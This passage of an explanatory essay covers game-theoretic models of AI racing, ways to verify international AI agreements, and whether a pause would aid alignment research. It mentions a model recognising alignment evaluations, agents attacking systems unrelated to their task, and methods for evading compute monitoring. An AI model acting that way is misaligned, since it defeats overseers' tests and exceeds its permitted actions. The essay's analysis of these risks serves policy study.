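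Other researchers also consider dangers besides misalignment. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of great-power conflict, damage to liberal democracy, and loss of control. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a game between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the stable result. He then adds risks that build up over time, including misuse, proliferation, and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

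These other dangers may not be enough to keep restraint stable, because an aligned AI is also more useful to its owner, which makes the prize larger. In the example where the other dangers cost 2.5, suppose that *A* rises from 10 to 14 once the technology is dependable. The gain from accelerating then rises from 2 to 3, and restraint stops being stable even though the other dangers still cost 2.5.

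The effect of solving alignment also depends on how close AGI is. In a version of the game where countries choose a pace and keep it until AGI arrives, Abraham and colleagues add the returns each country earns along the way. In the earlier case, with *A* at 10 and a remaining shared cost of 1, the gain from accelerating exceeds the cost by 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, careful development must earn at least 1 more. An agreement would therefore be easier to sustain if alignment were solved early than if it were solved when AGI was close. This holds only if careful development earns more in the meantime, and a country that accelerates might pull ahead commercially too.

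### Why greater danger might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about whether fear of catastrophe delays deployment. In his model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when players deploy AGI. If he is right, the danger was not holding anyone back, so solving alignment would not remove a reason for restraint.

Tan compares leading with following at the moment of deployment. The leader pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the AI is aligned, and the players divide its value *V*, with a share *S* going to the follower. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player *D*. The payoffs are:

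- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading becomes the better choice once *V* reaches *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), which does not contain *D*.

Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0. Players deploy once the AI is worth 12.5, however bad a catastrophe would be. If each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the leader breaks even only when the AI is worth 37.5. If each would lose 1,000, the leader breaks even at 262.5. Tan calls the range between the deployment threshold and the leader's break-even value the "suicide region". Players in this region deploy at an expected loss because waiting would leave them with the same danger and no prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find similar behaviour among firms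 in crowded markets.

Alignment progress helps in this model. If the loss from catastrophe stays at 100 and π rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the break-even value falls from 37.5 to 15.8, while the value at which players deploy falls only from 12.5 to 10.5. Players deploy slightly sooner, but the chance of catastrophe falls by three quarters.

Tan attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. They model the choice before a race begins, when a rival may match a country's restraint, while he models a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. The payoffs in the RAND model support this explanation. A country facing a cautious rival can avoid *c* by holding back, so the size of *c* matters. If the rival is already accelerating, the country incurs *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model.

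The pressure to deploy early comes from the winner-takes-all assumption. If the follower received 40% of the value in the example, players would wait until the AI was worth 62.5. The leader would break even at that same value, so the suicide region would disappear. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can avoid the disaster, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive.

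He also describes a case where danger speeds up the race. Suppose each player thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 75%. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, each would deploy at a value of 6.25 instead of 12.5, to stop the rival from deploying a system it considers less safe. A worse catastrophe would make them deploy even sooner. Alignment methods that both sides had and trusted would remove this motive, but a method that only one side had could strengthen it.

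But rivals already in a race will not always keep going regardless of what the other does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two such firms in *Racing to Ruin*, each of which can stop for good. A firm continues whatever its rival does when risk is low, but when risk is high it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, a firm can stop first and expect its rival to follow. Neither then continues past the point where the chance of disaster per unit of time outweighs the proportional rise in profit from further development.

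In this model, greater danger does deter firms from further development, and alignment progress weakens that deterrent. Suppose further development raises a firm's profit by 20% per unit of time, while the chance of disaster per unit of time starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points with each unit. The firms stop after 10 units. If an alignment advance halves the chance of disaster at every level of capability, they stop after 20.

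Some AI executives have described their position similarly. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, replied "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. Both men made restraint depend on what their rivals did, though public statements are weak evidence of what either company would do.

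### Faster safety progress and a milder danger

Better alignment can mean that safety research keeps up with new capabilities more easily, or that falling behind is less dangerous. The two changes have opposite effects in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can slow down and speed up again.

Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 to 1. The capability frontier is the more advanced firm's capability level. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster occurs, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate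 β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other and with the safety threshold advance together at speed *g*, and a firm that gets ahead may wait for its rival to catch up. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, two cutoffs determine which pattern is stable:

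- **(1 − *g*)(α − β)** is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is lower than this, the growth is worth the risk and permanent pacing is not stable.
- **(1 − *g*)α** is the growth that a leading firm gives up if it slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is higher than this, slowing down pays even then, so permanent racing is not stable.

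When the hazard lies between the cutoffs, both patterns are stable. The table sets α at 2 and β at 1.

| Safety speed *g* | Hazard | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Stable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Only pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Racing or pacing |

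In the first three rows, the hazard stays at 0.3 while safety research speeds up. Pacing first becomes possible and then becomes the only stable pattern, because firms give up less growth by staying safe. In the fourth row, *g* is back at 0.8 but the hazard is half as large, and only racing is stable. Safety progress therefore favours restraint when it helps safety research catch up faster, but weakens restraint when it makes the danger milder.

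The balance depends on the hazard divided by 1 − *g*, where 1 − *g* is the speed at which a racing frontier pulls away from safety. Halving the hazard halves this ratio, so safety research must also halve 1 − *g* to restore it, as it does between the fourth and fifth rows. A new method for aligning each generation of models as it arrives would mainly raise *g*, while better ways to contain a system that nobody fully understands would mainly lower the hazard.

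Reducing the danger does harm only if it ends restraint that already existed. Two firms that are pacing at a *g* of 0.8 and a hazard of 0.3 face no risk. If an alignment advance lowers the hazard to 0.15 and they start to race, they face a 14% chance of disaster in each unit of time. But if they were already racing, the same advance lowers that chance from 26% to 14%.

An agreement is worth most in the second row of the table, where both firms do better by pacing but neither can bring it about alone. It could move them from racing to pacing, and it could be self-enforcing, meaning that each side keeps it because that side would be worse off breaking it. At a *g* of 0.5, such an agreement would fail without outside enforcement, while at 0.9 the firms can pace without an agreement. Faster safety research therefore complements an agreement at first and later becomes a substitute for it.

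This pattern is less consistent if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the gap between capability and safety. Racing can then remain stable even if safety research moves almost as fast as development, unless the hazard grows steeply enough. If safety starts far behind, firms race even under the pacing strategy, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up. Long delays before rivals can see each other's progress also make pacing harder to sustain.

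Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profit, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A state may care less about growth and more about security. If it minds its rival's progress almost as much as it values its own, β is close to α. With β at 1.8 instead of 1, the lower cutoff in the first row falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and pacing becomes possible there too. Fear of a rival's progress can therefore support restraint if the rival would respond to a slowdown by slowing as well.

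States also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. Suppose the true hazard is 0.3 and *g* is 0.8, but misleading tests lead two pacing governments to believe the hazard is 0.15. They start to race, expecting a 14% chance of disaster per unit of time when the true chance is 26%. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks the same way, and note that differing perceptions would change the game. In the LessWrong example, a government that put the chance of losing control at 5% would gain by breaking a pause, even if its rival still put the chance at 20%.

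## Can technical research make an AI agreement checkable?

Two governments can both prefer mutual restraint to a race and still race, because neither can see whether the other is holding back. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, each state's payoff is 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 4 if it races alone. If the two agree to hold back, and *d* is the chance that cheating is detected early enough for the other side to race too, the average payoff from cheating is 4 − 2*d*. This exceeds the payoff of 3 from keeping the agreement whenever *d* is below 0.5. Research that raises *d* from 0.2 to 0.4 would not by itself remove the incentive to cheat, but a further rise to 0.6 would make the agreement self-enforcing.

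Doubts about a rival also influence governments that have not signed an agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues observed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that lawmakers in the United States and China each appeared to be backing away from more ambitious AI rules to avoid falling behind the other country.

### What an inspection gives away

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies to AI the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its adversary is complying, but that access can also expose weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is both enough for the inspecting state and tolerable for the inspected one. Otherwise, two states may want the same limit and still fail to agree on how to check it. In 1963, for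 example, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, and the treaty they signed did not ban underground tests.

The problem is worse for AI because an inspector could easily take the secret by copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights has the model, whereas counting missiles does not give an inspector a missile. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between declaring what computing equipment a state owns and declaring how the state uses it. They consider the first much less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

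Daley warns that progress on one part of the problem can make another part worse. Better AI analysis helps inspectors find violations in a state's records, but it also helps them infer secrets from those records, so the state may want to hand over less. Opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state can then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access. Research that increases detection and the exposure of secrets equally doesn't bring the two states closer to agreement, because they need methods that give more assurance for each secret put at risk.

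Even excellent verification methods would not help if one side had no interest in a deal. Daley considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but accept no cap on capability. Both might value the warning if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. If the country in the lead expected its advantage to last, it would have little reason to accept monitoring.

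### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues consider rules on work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The state really did the work it declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no hidden data centres.

A party that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, it will build a hidden data centre and have an 80% chance of going undetected.

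Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which would cover all four points in a different way. Weak methods are more useful in combination. If two independent layers each have a 30% chance of catching a cheat, together they have a 51% chance, which is just enough to deter cheating in the example with *d*.

**Security features inside AI chips** would give inspectors the clearest view. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a record of the code, data and model behind each result. Confidential Computing could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights, and keep the owner from tampering with the tests. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

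A state could evade this layer by breaking a chip's security or by planting a weakness in it during design or manufacture. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand such an attack. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

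**Network taps** are separate devices that would record a random sample of the data passing between AI chips, so inspectors would not have to rely on the chips themselves. Inspectors would compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. The inspected state might tamper with a tap to hide undeclared work, or fear that the tap contains hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. Both sides could vet a shared design, watch the devices being made and take some apart at random. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues also list the traffic analysis as an open problem, since inspectors would have to confirm that a cluster ran only the declared job.

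Analog sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. From these readings, inspectors would estimate how much computing a data centre did and check whether the declared jobs account for it. They would also rerun random segments of those jobs to see whether the results roughly match. The reruns could take place in a trusted cluster, where the inspectors supply and secure the machines while the inspected state controls what information leaves. The inspectors might receive only a "pass" or "fail".

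A state could try to forge the record of a training run it never carried out, or overstate how much computing its jobs need and use the difference for something else. Small violations could also go undetected within the margin of error. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this layer of verification still needed suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better models of how much power a given job should use.

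A recent experiment suggests that sensors able to detect undeclared AI training may be feasible. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip most used for AI. He fitted a detector only to permitted activity, which was idling and inference (running a finished model to answer requests), and then tried to hide training from it in five ways. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. When training alternated with declared inference, it caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

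Kimpson's detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour, so they would need to combine readings before accusing anyone. A more serious weakness is that the detector learns what permitted work looks like from a reference recording that inspectors make. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore need another way to confirm what the chip was doing during the recording.

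**Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence** are the remaining three layers. All three could uncover any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. A state could evade the first two by confining the secret to a few loyal people who lie well, and the third by hiding its activity from foreign spies. These methods are closest to ready because governments have long experience with them and they need little new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but third parties would find their evidence harder to check.

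Hidden data centres are especially hard to monitor because sensors and taps work only on equipment that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also favour tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. Chips are easier to track because few companies make advanced ones, whereas data centres could become harder to find if improvements in distributed training let many small sites act as one large one.

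Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance sooner. Their working paper drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, so their optimism about six strong layers rests on plausible designs that haven't been tested against a real adversary.

### Physical access in place of technology

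Scher and Thiergart find that greater access for inspectors, such as visits to data centres, can often take the place of missing technology. For example, a chip could prove roughly where it is by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, so this method needs more secure chips. Governments could instead send inspectors to count the chips in the data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed, and they could start doing so immediately.

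Visits could also help enforce a ban on large training runs. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out only short streams of text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve users, but the groups could not train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need physical access, and existing equipment would need minor changes, but inspectors would not need to see code.

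Political will and technical tools are therefore partly substitutes at this stage. Verification requires less engineering when a government opens its data centres to inspectors, and another visit adds less when a tool can do the checking remotely. But a visit exposes secrets, and a government under threat may refuse one, so better tools are most useful where trust is lowest. Tools also require some political will, because a state must let someone install the sensors.

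Scher and Thiergart think that governments with enough political will could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even if verification had to begin very soon. They also think that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. Both can be true because an early agreement would rely heavily on inspectors, while a later one could rely more on machines.

### How quickly must cheating come to light?

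AI companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn about an advance only after a delay. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model of two firms that can either race or pace themselves to match safety progress. Each firm sees its rival's capability only after a lag *L*, when the rival deploys what it has built. A firm that secretly speeds up during the lag gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, where *g* is the speed of safety progress. The rival can race once it finds out, but it cannot undo the lead.

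Low risk makes pacing unstable however short the lag is, and high enough risk makes it stable however long the lag is. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing holds only if the lag is no longer than a limit, *L*\*. When the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant λ, their condition for the middle range simplifies to the following comparison, with payoffs measured relative to current profit:

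- Value of cheating: (1 − e^(−*aL*))/*a* + e^(−*aL*)/*b*
- Value of pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

Here *r* is the rate at which firms discount future profit, *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. As before, α and β measure how much a firm gains from its own capability and loses from its rival's. The first term in the value of cheating is the profit the cheater earns before its rival finds out, and the second is its profit once both are racing. *L*\* is the lag at which cheating and pacing are worth the same.

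The table uses α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.8 and *r* = 3. One unit of time is how long a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | None |
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.45 | Any |

Suppose the hazard is 0.30, which permits a lag of up to 0.31 units of time before hidden progress is detected. Pacing fails if the lag is 0.5, but becomes possible if better monitoring halves it to 0.25. If an alignment advance then makes the danger milder, lowering the hazard to 0.25, the permitted lag falls to 0.13 and pacing becomes unstable again. Faster safety progress has the opposite effect. With the hazard still at 0.30, raising *g* from 0.80 to 0.82 extends the permitted lag from 0.31 to 0.49. Alignment research can therefore make inspectors' work either harder or easier.

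Quick detection does not guarantee restraint, because racing by both firms also remains stable at every detection lag in the middle range. But a shorter lag gives two sides that agree to pace themselves a reason to keep the agreement.

Placing outsiders inside AI companies could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from an "embedded evaluator" such as METR, which tests AI models and could track a company's internal research before any product launch. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, also wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to station staff at leading AI companies. Such evaluators could start work without new hardware if the agreement were between companies in one country. An agreement between rival states would face the dilemma Coe and Vaynman describe, because each government would have to trust people who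 might carry its companies' secrets home.

### More tools, more possible agreements

Verification research affects what states can agree on as well as whether they will keep their word. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a LessWrong survey by a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites watching for violations, and that better tools would allow them to be turned back on. IFP similarly warns that without such tools, "pacing" could come to mean a complete pause.

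Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two intermediate possibilities. Inspectors might be able to confirm that chips are running only permitted models, which would support a worldwide pause on training while existing AI stayed in use. Or they might be able to check training itself, for instance by confirming that a run stayed below a compute limit. This is probably harder, but it would allow some development to continue. Lui supports work on the easier method but cautions against staking nearly everything on it. The choice matters politically because, with only the easier method, inspectors could verify a pause on training but not a milder limit.

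| What inspectors can confirm | What states could agree on |
|---|---|
| A data centre is switched off | A shutdown |
| Its chips run only permitted models | A pause on training, with existing models still in use |
| A training run stayed below a limit | A cap on training |
| A model passed agreed safety tests | Development or release subject to those tests |

A milder agreement is easier to accept. Suppose a government rates the danger an agreement would avert at 6, the loss from shutting its data centres at 10 and the loss from capping training at 3. It would reject a shutdown but accept a cap if it could check that its rival was complying. A new tool for checking compliance could therefore make an agreement possible even if nobody's view of the danger changed. This is the strongest case for treating verification research and diplomacy as complements.

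The benefit depends on states using the new options well. A government that could have accepted a strict pause might hold out for a weaker limit once tools made one verifiable. Scher and Thiergart still expect effective verification to help states reach agreements, as they say it has in the past.

### How much of this is alignment research?

Most verification research is not alignment research, a distinction Reuel and colleagues also draw. Secure chips, network taps, power sensors and chip registers come mainly from hardware engineering, cryptography and signal processing. Funders who want checkable agreements therefore cannot assume that general alignment spending will pay for these tools.

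Model evaluations are more closely connected to alignment. An agreement between states to release a model only after it passes certain safety tests is only as good as the tests. Scher and Thiergart note that evaluation science is still at an early stage, so inspectors might have the right model on a secure machine and still be unable to confirm that it is safe. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect tests would be of little use if inspectors could not run them confidentially or did not know that a hidden model existed. Hardware research and evaluation research are therefore complements for any agreement about what models can or will do.

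Models that recognise tests make such an agreement harder to check. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Interpretability research might help, because it does not depend only on the model's behaviour. But inspectors would need to analyse the weights, which are the secret developers most want to protect. Inspectors would therefore also need something like confidential computing.

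Alignment would matter most if states used AI systems as inspectors. IFP describes a trusted system that would examine a rival's confidential records and report only whether the rival had broken the agreement. The system's memory would then be wiped. This could ease Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, since no person would see the secrets. But both states would have to trust the system to follow its instructions and favour neither side. Scher and Thiergart also discuss training AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements. They think a few years of research could probably achieve this for 2024's AI systems, but that it might be as hard as alignment in general for much more capable ones.

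A limit on training computation can miss capability gains that come from better algorithms. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A training cap at that level would have allowed all of those models, even with perfect verification.

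A fixed cap on computation also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer could get from a permitted run what once required nine times the limit. Baker and colleagues accept that states probably cannot hold back a given capability indefinitely by restricting computation. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. States that wanted a lasting limit would have to keep lowering the cap or set it by what models can do. Setting it by what models can do would make states rely more on evaluations, which belong to the part of technical safety research closest to alignment.

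### The push to build the tools

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They worried that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of buying time, which they said was missing because the necessary technical and governance tools did not exist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

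The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI. The signatories' personal comments show that they hoped for different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted to establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, and hoped that companies would begin designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make matters worse. Fudenberg and Koh note another objection to slowing frontier AI development, which is that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits.

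IFP examined the reasoning behind the statement and found evidence that companies were moving towards automated AI research, but thought the arguments about serious risks and the value of pacing were harder to test. It still recommended preparing, partly because verification tools would have other uses. For example, companies could use them to prove to one another that they were not training models on dangerous virology data.

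According to IFP, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, even by an optimistic count. Interest in the subject extends beyond this group. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a May meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

IFP's main proposal is a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists, led jointly by CAISI and industry. It would give researchers access to AI hardware, which few of them can afford. A rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million, and a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would also coordinate the construction of a data centre whose activity others could fully verify. Separately, IFP wants two US research funders, the defence agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation,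 to set up verification programmes. It also asks intelligence agencies to get better at locating foreign computing power and finding out how it is used, in case states need an agreement before the other tools are ready.

The consortium would also run a contest to find weaknesses in the tools. Teams would receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. They could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. Much of the existing evidence lacks this kind of test, and a method that works when everyone cooperates may fail against an opponent with money and a reason to defeat it.

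Developers have made some progress since the statement. Kimpson published his sensor test in November 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove cryptographically that each answer came from it. Anthropic lists checking compliance with pacing requirements as one possible use.

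FlashProve still adds a large overhead to running a model, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts at 70 to 95 times. If a provider had to prove only one randomly chosen answer in a thousand, the overhead would fall to between 7% and 10%. But a proof about an answer doesn't show what other work a data centre has done. A state could prove that every declared answer came from a permitted model while training a forbidden one on other chips in the same data centre, so inspectors would still need sensors, taps or visits to detect the training.

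## What would an agreement do for alignment research, and what would it cost?

An agreement to slow AI development could give researchers more time to solve alignment before anyone builds a system too powerful to control. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that in some realistic scenarios, AI kills or disempowers everyone unless people hold development back to give alignment research more time.

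### What would the time be for?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when people proposed a pause in 2023, the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Amodei compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are different because they misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. In one recent incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He now believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

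People who wanted an earlier pause had reasons that did not depend on how much researchers could learn from the models of the day. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. They argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous capabilities, so developers might pass the safe stopping point without noticing. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train. Delay also lets AI chips spread to more places and gives states time to build secret data centres.

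*We're not ready*, an earlier forum post, also says its author would have paused at once if the choice had been theirs. It argues that adequate protection needed information security that could take years to build and alignment breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. Engineers could have begun the security work without any advanced model to study, so Amodei's comparison with bacteria applies to only part of what a pause in 2023 might have achieved.

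Others doubt that a year or two would be enough now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) does not think researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems to help them. He wants a slowdown of many years, and because the United States' lead over China is nowhere near that long, he concludes that the slowdown probably has to be international.

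A more unusual proposal is to use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the hardest questions to wiser successors. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. A commenter on the project's announcement wanted a longer pause so that this enhancement could come first. A co-author of the plan replied that a large rise in intelligence across the whole population was very unlikely even within 60 years.

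### A simple model of research and time

The following formula is only an illustration of how extra time and better research affect each other. Let *a* now stand for the yearly rate at which alignment research succeeds and *T* for the number of years before dangerous systems arrive. The chance that researchers succeed in time is 1 − e^(−*aT*). If *a* is 0.1, researchers who have not yet succeeded have roughly a 10% chance of doing so in the next year.

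| Research rate *a* | Chance of success in 2 years | Chance of success in 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Doubling the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.15 to the chance of success if researchers have two years, and 0.25 if they have six. More time makes better research more valuable here, so the two are complements. They are substitutes when the rate doubles from 0.5 to 1. That adds 0.23 with two years but only 0.05 with six, because researchers with six years would probably have succeeded anyway.

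The switch comes at *aT* = 1, where the chance of success is 63%. A small increase in the research rate raises the chance of success in proportion to *T*e^(−*aT*), which grows with *T* until *T* reaches 1/*a* and then shrinks. (The gain from doubling the rate peaks a little earlier, at *aT* = 0.69.) Time and research are therefore complements while the chance of success is below 63% and substitutes once it is higher.

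People who think alignment is very hard should see an agreement and a research programme as complements, while those who expect researchers to solve it soon have less reason to pursue both.

The formula also applies to the dispute about when to pause. Suppose a four-year pause today would let researchers work at a rate of 0.1, while the same pause a few years later, with more informative models to study, would let them work at 0.2. The chance of success is 33% with the early pause and 55% with the late one. But governments that wait might lose the opportunity to pause, either because a dangerous system arrives without warning or because chips have spread too widely to control. If failure is certain without a pause, waiting is better only when the risk of losing that opportunity is below 40%. Amodei's argument is about the difference between the two research rates, and Scher and colleagues'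 argument is about the risk of waiting too long.

### What decides the value of a delay

A delay in capabilities helps only if alignment work continues during it. Suppose that without an agreement, researchers would have two years to solve alignment, with a success rate of 0.2 per year, which gives them a 33% chance. If an agreement adds four years and the rate stays the same, their chance rises to 70%. If the rate falls to 0.05 during those four years, perhaps because funders lose interest or companies dismiss staff, the chance rises only to 45%.

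Much of the disagreement about pauses is about whether alignment researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones available. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that they do. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and in Belrose's account they spent those years on theory, philosophical arguments and occasional toy experiments, with poor results. Belrose took this as evidence of how alignment research would fare in a pause.

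The comparison is weaker for a pause that began today, because researchers would keep the models they already have. Some approaches also need little computing power. A critic of Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, put more hope in a few theorists, including MIRI's, than in the big companies, and expected the theorists not to need large clusters for decades. If the critic is right, a freeze on new models would barely slow the most promising work.

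Plan A would start the slowdown late enough for researchers to use much stronger AI. One of its authors said in *AI 2040 Plan A*, a discussion on the AI Alignment Forum, that many people would spend many years working with roughly human-level systems and would hopefully make progress on the hardest alignment questions. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone should rely on help from AI. Early systems might not solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would pose more of the danger researchers were trying to avoid. Researchers would also need a way to get useful work out of systems they had not yet aligned.

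Stockpiled compute could offset part of the gain. Suppose an agreement stops developers from training larger models for four years but lets them keep buying chips, and their stock doubles every year. When the agreement ends, they can start a training run with 16 times as much computing power as when it began. They would skip the intermediate models, so alignment researchers would never get to study them.

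In the worst case, stockpiling AI chips during a pause makes the pause harmful, because AI development jumps ahead when it ends. Suppose that without a pause, researchers would have four years to work at a rate of 0.2, giving them a 55% chance of success. A four-year pause lets them work on older models at a rate of 0.05, but the jump afterwards leaves them only two of the original four years. Their chance falls to 45%. They would have to work at a rate of at least 0.1 during the pause to break even. To guard against stockpiling, Scher and colleagues would let the countries running their proposed agreement limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

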